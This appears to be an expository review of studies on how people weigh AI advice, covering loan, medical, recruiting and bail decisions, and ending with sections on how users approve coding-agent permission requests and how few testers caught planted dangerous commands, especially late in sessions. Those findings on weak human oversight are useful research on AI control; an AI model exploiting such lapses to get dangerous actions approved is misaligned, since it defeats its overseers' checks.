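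After using the system, people still believed it had helped them, and those who expected more help took more risk. Brain responses to loss cards also differed between the two conditions. The link between expectation and risk fits the calculation above, in which a player takes more risk because she thinks her chance of success has gone up. It is weaker evidence than a simple comparison between the conditions would be, because people who expect a lot from a gadget may gamble differently from others.

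The game was also rigged so that participants almost never turned over a loss card, even when they took extra risks. This run of good luck could have strengthened their belief in the system. People whose AI really fails will see some of the failures, and an experiment with almost no losses cannot show how long they would keep taking extra risks after that.

The result also complicates any comparison between people with an AI and people without one. If those with an AI answer more questions or place more bets, part of the difference may come from expecting help. Researchers control for expectations in drug trials by giving some patients a placebo, but experiments on AI advice seldom include an equivalent. Comparing two AIs of different reliability mostly avoids this problem, provided people begin with the same expectations of both.

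### Belief, encouragement and advice

A machine could also increase risk-taking by encouraging it. Hanoch and colleagues (2020), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, used a task in which people pump up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing that balloon's earnings if it bursts. Some people did the task alone, some beside a silent robot, and others with a robot that urged them to keep pumping. People took more risk when the robot encouraged them, but the silent robot had no such effect.

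The robot encouraged players but did not claim to know when a balloon would burst. Its encouragement carried no information about the chance of success, so a rational player should have ignored it. It worked more like peer pressure than a forecast. The sham system gave neither encouragement nor information, so it could affect people only through what they believed about themselves.

An AI that gives real advice raises a person's estimate of success in some cases and lowers it in others, so it does not generally make a rational person bolder. This helps to explain why Elder et al. found that having an AI had little effect on how much risk the bettors took. The bettors' adviser sometimes recommended passing, and they had no reason to think that it made their team more likely to win. The card players, by contrast, believed that the system improved their own performance, which would make every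 card seem safer.

The bettors may also have had less room to become bolder, since their payoffs already encouraged them to bet. An AI that always encouraged people to act, or that they believed improved their own skill, might have had a larger effect even on them. The AI's reliability would matter little to such an effect, because the effect would depend on what people expected before they had seen the AI make a mistake.

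## Experiments on how people learn an AI's error rate

Participants in the simulated drone strikes had almost no way to find out that the robot's advice was worthless. Most people who use an AI have more information about its reliability. They may be told how accurate it is, see it make mistakes, or see a confidence level displayed with each recommendation. They can use any of these to estimate how reliable the AI is, but the estimate may be poor, and even when it is good, people do not always act on it.

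### What people assume about an unfamiliar AI

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied how people use an AI when they do not know how good it is. The 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They earned $3 if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

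The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. A random guess would be right a third of the time, so an AI that was right on only one did worse than chance. About half of the participants learned how many the AI got right before deciding whether to switch. The others knew only that an AI had made the guesses.

| | AI right 20% of the time | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
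|---|---|---|---|
| First guess correct, all participants | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy unknown | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy known | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Final guess correct, accuracy unknown | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Final guess correct, accuracy known | 25% | 44% | 46% |

People who did not know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whichever AI they had. In all three groups, they estimated on average that it had got about three of the five transcripts right, which was correct for the best AI and far too high for the worst. Other participants, who were paid for accurate estimates and made them before seeing the AI's guesses, gave similar estimates. So people assumed from the start that the AI was right about 60% of the time, and seeing its guesses without the correct answers gave them little reason to change their minds.

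Knowing the accuracy made people switch less often to the two weaker AIs. Among people with the worst AI, those who did not know this fell from about 31% accuracy on their first guesses to 26% on their final guesses, while those who knew stayed at about 25%. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from a bad AI, but both groups ended with almost the same accuracy, and the group that knew had less room to fall because its first guesses were worse. The evidence that disclosure reduced switching is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved decisions.

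Even people who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guess on 14% of the transcripts. This was usually a mistake. When such an AI is wrong, the right answer is equally likely to be either of the other two contestants, so someone who disagrees with it is right 40% of the time even with no ability to detect lies. Some participants may have been trying to find the one transcript that the AI got right.

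With the best AI, people switched too rarely. They would have got 60% right by copying it, but those who knew this got only 46%. They overestimated their own ability. On average, they thought their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, but only 37% were right. Someone who believes this has no reason to prefer an AI that is right 60% of the time.

### Comparing the AI's accuracy with one's own

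In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told students that an algorithm was 70% accurate, and trained them on the task with feedback so that they could compare their own accuracy with the algorithm's. In the second experiment, 162 students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on the easier trials but barely better than chance on the harder ones. They could request the algorithm's recommendation, which added a one-second wait.

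The students asked for advice on 8% of the easier trials and between 30% and 40% of the harder ones. They were right to ask rarely on the easier trials, because the algorithm was much worse than they were on those. But they should have asked every time on the harder trials, where they got 61% right and would have got 70% by always following the algorithm.

Students who had practiced the harder trials beforehand requested advice on 40% of them, compared with 30% for students who had practiced only the easier ones. The extra practice did not make students noticeably better at the task, so it probably increased requests by showing them how bad they were at it. Showing students a summary of their scores after each block of trials had no overall effect on requests, but among those who had practiced only the easier trials, it reduced requests from 24% of all trials to 15%. Liang and colleagues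 suspect that students used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

In the third experiment, the researchers told some of the 65 students that asking for advice on every harder trial would get them 70% right. These students asked on 56% of the harder trials, and those without the hint asked on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Requests rose during the experiment, which suggests the students were gradually learning to use the algorithm. They may also have asked less often because they wanted to get better at the task themselves, and copying an algorithm gives no practice.

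Liang and colleagues also looked for probability matching in two earlier experiments, where recommendations appeared automatically and students overruled some of them on harder trials. The group averages seemed consistent with matching, but the students' individual results did not show it. A group can follow advice 70% of the time because some members nearly always follow it and others rarely do. The evidence of matching among the bettors also came from group averages, which is another reason to be cautious about it.

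### Choosing among good and bad AIs

People often have to decide which of several AIs to use, and whether to use one. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market in which some of the AIs were bad. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AIs without seeing its answer first. Each correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10.

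Good AIs were right 90% of the time, and the payoffs in the paper imply that bad ones were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten AIs were bad, but participants did not know how many. A new set of AIs appeared after each decision, so participants could not stay with one that had worked. Some participants saw only the AIs' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. All the good AIs and a third of the bad ones had high scores.

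Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a Bayesian decision-maker. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The first four rows of the table follow from these figures, and the last two show what participants did.

| | Three bad AIs | Six bad AIs | Nine bad AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI chosen at random is right | 68% | 45% | 23% |
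| Chance that an AI with a high score is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Best choice without scores | Delegate | Decide alone | Decide alone |
| Best choice with scores | Delegate | Delegate | Decide alone |
| Delegated decisions that went to a bad AI, without scores | 32% | 57% | 92% |
| Delegated decisions that went to a bad AI, with scores | 6% | 35% | 85% |

The scores helped people choose better AIs. With six bad AIs, people who saw scores got nearly one more decision in ten right. But the scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, even though with six bad AIs the scores should have changed the best policy from never delegating to always delegating. Across people with and without scores, the share of decisions delegated fell from 60% with three bad AIs to 48% with six and 33% with nine, which was the right direction but much too small a change.

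Erlei and colleagues also conclude that people used the scores less well when bad AIs were more common. Much of that decline was unavoidable. With nine bad AIs, three of the four high-scoring AIs were bad, so picking one of them at random would give a bad AI 75% of the time. Participants chose a bad AI 85% of the time. With six bad AIs, the same strategy would give a bad AI 33% of the time, and participants chose one 35% of the time.

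Another 30 people faced one good AI and nine bad ones, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty. When they delegated, they chose it 92% of the time. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and risk aversion. Risk aversion is not a convincing explanation, because each decision earned either 30 coins or nothing, and even a very cautious person would do better with a 90% chance of 30 coins than a 55% chance. Overconfidence would fit the lie-detection results, in which people also overrated their own guesses.

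### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

The wording of accuracy information can affect people even when the facts are the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI that repeatedly made the same kind of error. In the first experiment, 175 people learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy.

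People were less likely to follow the AI's incorrect advice when the message emphasized its errors ("20% wrong" rather than "80% right"), although a perfectly rational person would treat the two descriptions alike. They were also less likely to make the same kind of error later, when they classified samples without the AI. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song used the same two ways of describing an AI's accuracy and found no difference between them. In those experiments, people trusted the AI less and accepted its advice less often when they had information about its accuracy than when they had none.

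In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than those who worked without the AI. Unlike much of the research on alarms, the second and third experiments found no significant difference between false alarms and misses in how readily people followed the AI.

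A general warning can make people more cautious, but because it doesn't include an error rate, they can't work out from it how cautious to be. Vicente and Matute's participants risked little by rejecting the AI's advice, since people did better without it. The same warning could do harm when the AI is more accurate than the person, because people would reject some correct advice.

### How little a short run of advice reveals

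People who do not know an AI's accuracy can try to learn it from experience, but this is difficult when errors are rare. An AI that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no errors in 20 recommendations. The table compares it with an AI that is right 85% of the time.

| Errors in 20 recommendations | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4% |
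| One | 38% | 14% |
| Two or more | 26% | 82% |

If one AI is right 95% of the time and another 85%, 20 recommendations without an error are about nine times as likely with the better AI, so they are good evidence that a person is using it. But in 20 recommendations, about a quarter of the people who use the better AI will see at least two errors, and more than a sixth of those who use the worse one will see at most one. A person needs 59 recommendations from the better AI to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they need 299.

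People need even longer to learn how far to trust each kind of advice, to take a risk or to pass. If the AI recommends a bet on half of the games, a bettor who has seen 20 recommendations has seen only ten of each kind. If the AI is right 95% of the time about both, there is a 60% chance that she has not yet seen it wrongly recommend a pass. She can at least check the result of a game she did not bet on, whereas a bank cannot find out whether a loan it refused would have been repaid.

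People can also fail to learn when errors are common. Erlei and colleagues asked participants six times how many of the ten AIs were bad. Participants guessed too high when three were bad and too low when six or nine were, and their guesses did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions. Yet the differences were large, since ten decisions delegated at random would on average produce about seven correct answers with three bad AIs but only about two with nine.

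One possible reason is that people learned about the AIs only by delegating. Someone who decided alone found out whether she had been right, but not whether an AI would have been. If she chose two bad AIs at the start, she might stop delegating and never discover that most of the others were good. This could explain why people were too pessimistic when only three AIs were bad, but not why they were too optimistic when nine were bad, since anyone who kept delegating would have seen many failures.

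### A single obvious failure

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested how people respond to a single error. In the first experiment, participants decided on ten fictional loan applications, each with a recommendation from an AI, an older type of decision support system or an experienced colleague. The researchers described all three advisers as more than 90% reliable. Half of the participants received only good recommendations. For the other half, the seventh recommendation was to give a full loan to someone with no job and a lot of debt.

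People who had seen this failure estimated afterwards that their adviser was 83% reliable, compared with 86% for those who had not. The true figures for the ten recommendations were 90% and 100%, so both groups guessed too low. Rieger and colleagues warn that such underestimates can lead people to underuse good advice.

However, ten recommendations are weak evidence, and participants never learned whether their decisions had been right. Even someone who could tell should not conclude that an adviser with a perfect record so far is 100% reliable. If she starts out thinking that every level of reliability is equally likely, her best estimate is

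(correct recommendations + 1) / (all recommendations + 2).

This rule gives 92% after ten correct recommendations out of ten, and 83% after nine. The estimates of people who had seen a failure therefore matched the rule almost exactly, while the others' estimates were too low. But the researchers had also told participants that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, which should have raised both estimates.

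The failure lowered the average estimate by only about four percentage points. A small drop is reasonable for someone who accepts that the adviser is about 90% reliable, because such an adviser has a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten recommendations. A larger drop would also have been reasonable, since a recommendation this bad suggests that the adviser doesn't understand loans.

Participants who saw the failure deviated more from the recommended loans, by 3,905 on average compared with 2,601. This is weak evidence that they became warier of later recommendations, because the measure covers all ten applications and apparently includes the faulty one, where a sensible person would disagree anyway. If the figures are averages per application, a disagreement of about 13,000 over that one loan would account for the whole difference. Rieger and colleagues also excluded 19 people who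 had followed the bad recommendation exactly, and excluding them would have made the difference larger.

The excluded participants made up about one in eight of those who received the bad recommendation. In two further experiments, the share was about one in five for simulated X-rays and about one in six for chemical containers. Rieger and colleagues could not tell whether these people trusted the adviser too much or were not paying attention.

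Among the remaining participants, the failure reduced trust more in these two experiments than in the one on loans. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people reacted more strongly because the possible consequences were worse. The kind of error may also have affected their reactions. The loan adviser wrongly recommended acting, while the advisers in the other two experiments wrongly reported that a dangerous sample was safe.

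### Do people punish machines for their mistakes?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the alternative. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make errors.

Arkes and colleagues (1986) found something similar when they gave participants a simple rule for predicting from school grades which students had received honors. The rule was right 70% of the time, and some participants read that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than they would have by following it. They departed from it more when they got feedback after each prediction. Feedback shows people each time the rule fails, which may tempt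 them to think they could have avoided the error.

Later evidence suggests that people do not generally react this way to machines. In three experiments, Rieger and colleagues found no sign that a failure damaged trust in the AI or the decision support system more than trust in the human colleague. People trusted the colleague more whether or not the adviser had failed. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not present the human adviser as an expert, so people may have expected more from the machine. Their own results are limited because each participant saw at most one failure, and some may not have believed that their adviser was a real person.

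Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people sometimes gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, although experts tended to give the algorithm's advice too little weight. In a study by Bigman and Gray (2018), people preferred a doctor to an equally good algorithm but changed their minds when they learned that the algorithm would do better. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed most of the wrong answers they received from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had secretly varied. Algorithm aversion therefore seems to depend on whether people notice an algorithm's errors and what they think the alternative is.

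### When the AI reports its confidence

An AI's confidence in each recommendation might help people tell which ones are wrong, which its overall error rate cannot do. The AI in the earlier example is right 95% of the time on home games and 60% on away games, or 85% overall when five games in seven are at home. If it reports 85% confidence before every game, its confidence matches its average accuracy but does not help a bettor who stands to win 10 or lose 5 decide when to overrule it. If it instead reports 95% for home games and 60% for away games, she can see that she should ignore its advice to pass on away games. Confidence can only help in this way if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

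Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, tested whether people benefit from seeing an AI's confidence. The 201 participants identified plants and animals in 32 photographs. They first chose from six labels without help, then saw the AI's ranking of the labels and chose again. About half of them also saw the probability the AI gave each label, as a number and a colored bar.

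| | AI's ranking only | Ranking and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52% | 57% |
| Average confidence | 56% | 58% |
| Correct answers, plants | 46% | 53% |
| Correct answers, animals | 59% | 63% |

The probabilities made people more accurate without making them significantly more confident, so their confidence was closer to their accuracy. But people did no better than the AI, whose first choice was right 59% of the time. On animals, which they knew more about than plants, they did about as well as the AI, which got 62% right.

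The probabilities may have helped mainly by persuading more people to accept the AI's first choice. Average accuracy moved closer to the AI's, and individual scores varied less, with a standard deviation of five percentage points instead of nine. If people had been good at recognizing the AI's errors, they should have been more accurate than the AI.

They had limited means of doing so. The AI gave the correct label a probability above 50% in only 15 of the 32 photographs, so the probabilities were often a weak guide. A low probability can alert people to a likely error, but they also need to know the right answer, and the participants had identified only 36% of the photographs without help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) likewise found that information about uncertainty improved people's trust in an AI, but improved their accuracy only if they knew enough to make up for the AI's weaknesses.

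A displayed probability at least varies from case to case. A chatbot can also suggest confidence through its wording, which need not vary with its accuracy. The people who answered questions about films received fluent answers from a chatbot that were nearly all wrong, yet they were far more confident on average than people who worked alone.

### Reported trust and actual behaviour

To find out whether an AI's errors have affected people, researchers often ask how much they trust it. In the loan experiment, average trust was 78 out of 100 after a failure and 81 without one, and the difference just missed statistical significance. In the X-ray and chemical experiments, both trust and agreement with the recommendations fell significantly. But if the agreement measure included the faulty recommendation, rejecting that one recommendation would have lowered it, and people could have reported less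 trust while using the rest of the advice as before. To measure a change in behaviour, researchers would have to count only the decisions made after the failure.

Comparing the advisers in the loan experiment avoids this problem, because they all made the same recommendations. Participants rated their trust in the human colleague at 85 and in the AI at 76. Yet they rated the two as equally reliable and deviated about equally from their recommendations. When asked who should judge a loan application of their own, they preferred the AI.

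Behaviour can also change when reported trust does not, so a study that measures only trust can miss the effect. In the photograph experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, seeing the AI's probabilities made people's answers more accurate, but people with and without the probabilities gave the AI the same average rating for trustworthiness, 3.5 out of 5.

Asking people to estimate an AI's accuracy can affect how they use it. In the lie-detection study, some participants estimated the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch to its guesses, while others did so at the end. Estimating first significantly changed how often people switched to the worst AI, although both groups gave similar estimates.

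## Evidence from professionals and deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments on bets, alarms and chatbots were students or online workers, who knew little about the task and had little to lose. A radiologist or a judge has years of training and has to answer for the result. This might make professionals better at recognizing an AI's errors, or just less willing to follow its advice.

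In experiments on professionals, researchers control the advice and know or agree on the right answers, but the cases are usually old or invented, and no patient is at risk. Researchers can also observe people who use an AI in their work. Those decisions have real consequences, but it is often impossible to tell which ones were right. People also choose how to use the AI, so heavy and light users may differ in other ways.

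### Radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 professional radiologists diagnose chest conditions in 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the patient's X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five specialists as the right answer.

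The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their probability estimates moved significantly towards the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident, with a probability near zero or one, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped with cases the radiologists were unsure about and did harm with cases they were sure about. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

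More information cannot make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it. So the radiologists must have combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment badly. To find out how, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without the AI. Some radiologists read 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart so they would forget their earlier answers. Others read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

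Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to see in logarithms:

log odds after the prediction = a × log(likelihood ratio) + b × log odds before it.

For a rational radiologist, a and b are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what she already knows. She gives the AI's prediction too little weight if a is below 1, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, and too much if a is above 1, which they call automation bias. She can also get the likelihood ratio wrong by treating the prediction as independent of her own reading when both depend on the same features of the X-ray.

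In the model that best fit the data, the radiologists gave about the right weight to their own information but too little to the AI's predictions, which they treated as independent evidence.

Giving the AI too little weight would have done no harm by itself. A radiologist who does this ends up with an estimate between her first one and the correct one, so if her estimate crosses her threshold for treatment, the correct one must cross it too. Any change she makes to her decision is therefore justified, though she will miss some changes she should have made.

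Counting the same evidence twice is more dangerous. Suppose a radiologist should recommend treatment if the chance of disease is above 0.80, and she estimates it at 0.70 because of a shadow on the X-ray. The AI's prediction is four times as likely for patients with the disease as for patients without it, but it is based entirely on the same shadow, so her estimate should stay at 0.70. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, her estimate rises to 0.82 even when she gives it only half its weight (a = 0.5), and she wrongly recommends treatment.

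People can therefore follow an AI too little overall and still make new mistakes because of it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The radiologists also took longer when they had the AI, which is another reason to separate them. However, all the radiologists had the same AI, so the experiment does not show whether they would have given more weight to a better one.

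### Dermatologists

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer on a similar scale, and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on five of the images. The dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate, but they didn't know which answers were wrong.

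The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, while copying the AI would have given them 79%. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 14% of cases (82 of 569).

These two figures suggest that the dermatologists could not tell good advice from bad, but the scoring may partly explain them. Answers between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a small move towards the middle could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Someone who had confidently chosen the wrong side had to move much further to reach a correct answer. Küper and colleagues also found that people moved slightly further towards the AI's answer when it was right.

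The dermatologists had little help recognizing the AI's errors. The researchers chose the errors at random, regardless of image difficulty, and also randomized the AI's displayed confidence. The dermatologists could therefore judge the advice only by looking at the lesion again. A real AI might fail more often on certain kinds of lesion, which dermatologists could learn to recognize.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct their errors when it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong. In Berger and colleagues' terms, trust was associated with a greater readiness to accept advice, not a better ability to judge it. More experienced dermatologists tended to trust the AI less and were less likely to change their answers in either case. Experience made no significant difference to how much the AI improved their accuracy.

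More trust would probably have helped this group overall. If the dermatologists had been ten percentage points more likely to change their answer in both situations, they would have corrected about 138 more errors and given up about 57 more correct answers, raising their accuracy by another 1.5 points. When an AI is considerably more accurate than its user, following it more often can be worthwhile even if the user also accepts more wrong advice.

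The evidence that trust caused these differences is limited. Trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how far people moved towards the AI's answers. People also completed the trust questionnaire after the task, so following the AI might have led them to report more trust.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

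| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The errors clearly did harm, even though the physicians had training and did not have to use the AI.

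These averages include the three cases on which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the whole difference came from the other three. If all six cases were also about equally hard, the physicians with wrong advice chose the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the other three cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Many physicians must have rejected the wrong advice or never looked at it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that most, but not all, participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

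Both groups had advice from an AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The difference between the groups includes both the harm from wrong recommendations and the lost benefit of correct ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, which included people without an AI, correct AI answers raised accuracy more than wrong ones lowered it.

Experience partly protects professionals from being misled by an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but some later ones were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion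 was wrong, although the most experienced lost the least accuracy.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that radiologists gave an AI too little weight. Dratsch's result concerns cases in which the advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that radiologists gave to all of the AI's predictions. Dratsch's radiologists had also just seen a run of correct suggestions and had good reason to expect more, while those in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities that were often uncertain.

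A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether extra information could help physicians recognize wrong advice. In the trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and colored traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

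The ratings for individual recommendations probably accounted for most of the effect, because a benchmark figure is a poor guide to a set in which the researchers had degraded half of the recommendations. But the physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

### Recruiters with a better AI

In the medical experiments, doctors underused an AI or followed it when it was wrong. In an experiment with 181 recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI that helped them assess job applicants. He found that recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and made some worse decisions.

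Effort can explain this, as it did for the bettor who stopped doing research once she had the 85% AI. Suppose a recruiter can either accept the AI's recommendation at once or read the application closely. When she reads closely, she catches 60% of the AI's errors and adds none of her own. But close reading is tiring, so she will do it only if it raises her accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

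| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if she accepts every recommendation | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy if she reads closely | 90% | 94% |
| Gain from reading closely | 15 points | 9 points |
| What she does | Reads closely | Accepts |
| Resulting accuracy | 90% | 85% |

The better AI saves the recruiter work but leaves her employer with worse decisions. In this example, she stops reading closely once the AI is more than about 83% accurate. At that point, the accuracy of her decisions falls from 93% to 83%, and it doesn't recover until the AI is 93% accurate. If an experiment compared two AIs on the same side of the 83% mark, the better one would improve decisions, but with one AI on each side, the better one could make them worse.

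The prediction that better advice always helps depends on two assumptions: that people have the same information of their own however good the AI is, and that they combine it correctly with the advice. Neither assumption always holds, because the radiologists combined the information badly and Dell'Acqua's recruiters gathered less of their own when the AI was better.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

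Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomized trial on real court decisions in Wisconsin. They tested a risk score that comes with a recommendation on how strictly to treat a defendant before trial, and judges saw the score in only some cases, chosen at random. The judges departed from the AI's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and having the score made little difference to the accuracy of their decisions.

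When a judge chooses between release and detention, release is the risky option. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have committed another crime, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate how a risk score changes the number of mistaken decisions without knowing how many detained defendants would have reoffended. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to judges who see no score and another 1,000 to judges who see one. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 140 reoffend and 560 do not. With it, they release 720, of whom 142 reoffend and 578 do not. Because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. The score has therefore led to about two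 more mistaken releases and 18 fewer unnecessary detentions.

The 30% figure doesn't measure how well the judges used the AI, which depends on how often they were right when they disagreed with it. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. If the judges are right in 60% of disagreements, they are six percentage points more accurate overall than the AI (0.30 × 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.40). If they are right in half, they are as accurate as the AI, and if they are right in fewer than half, they would do better to always follow it.

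Nor does it show how much the AI influenced them, since judges who never saw the recommendations would still agree with many of them.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before a step that could do damage, and approving the step is the risky option. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve individual commands and sometimes an overall plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests but reject 39% of the plans.

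Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. It published the figure to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Users may well be inattentive, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone. If 30 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a user who rejects exactly those 30 has the same approval rate as one who rejects 3% of commands at random.

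| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Commands approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Dangerous commands rejected | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Safe commands rejected | 0 of 970 | About 29 of 970 |

An approval rate of 97% could even be too low. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects 30 of them rejects at least 29 safe ones. Users may reject safe commands for other reasons, such as wanting the work done differently. This could also explain why they reject so many plans, so the 39% is not clear evidence that people check plans more carefully for errors.

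The 97% also covers only the requests that users see. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for some kinds of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. People who have switched requests off are not counted in the approval rate. If users give standing permission mainly for commands they consider safe, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, which would make a high approval rate more worrying.

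Anthropic reports an experiment testing whether people notice dangerous commands, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

This is much stronger evidence of poor oversight than the approval rate. If the testers approved 97% of ordinary commands, as users do, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8 and their response bias (c) about −1.5. They would have had some ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but would have leaned so strongly towards approval that they seldom rejected either. The true figures could be quite different, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected ordinary commands.

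Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have grown tired and stopped reading, or learned from a long run of harmless commands that danger was unlikely. Learning from the agent's record in this way is rational, though even a very rare error can justify checking if it would do enough damage. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been people who approved commands quickly from the start.

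The testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at risk would have more to lose and might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Like participants in the simulated drone strikes, they had reason to take the task seriously but faced no real consequences.

### How experience changes the use of agents

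Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to The Decoder's report on the study, experienced users of Claude Code approve all of its actions automatically in a larger share of sessions than new users do, but do not intervene much more often. Other Anthropic data suggest that knowledge of the task's subject has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the agent did more work per instruction for people with more of this knowledge.

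More experienced dermatologists used the AI less, while more experienced programmers delegated more. A dermatologist who is confident in her own diagnosis has less need of a second opinion. A programmer still needs the code written, and her expertise helps her describe the task and judge the finished work. She can also interrupt an agent while it is working, so she may still be overseeing it even if she no longer approves each step.

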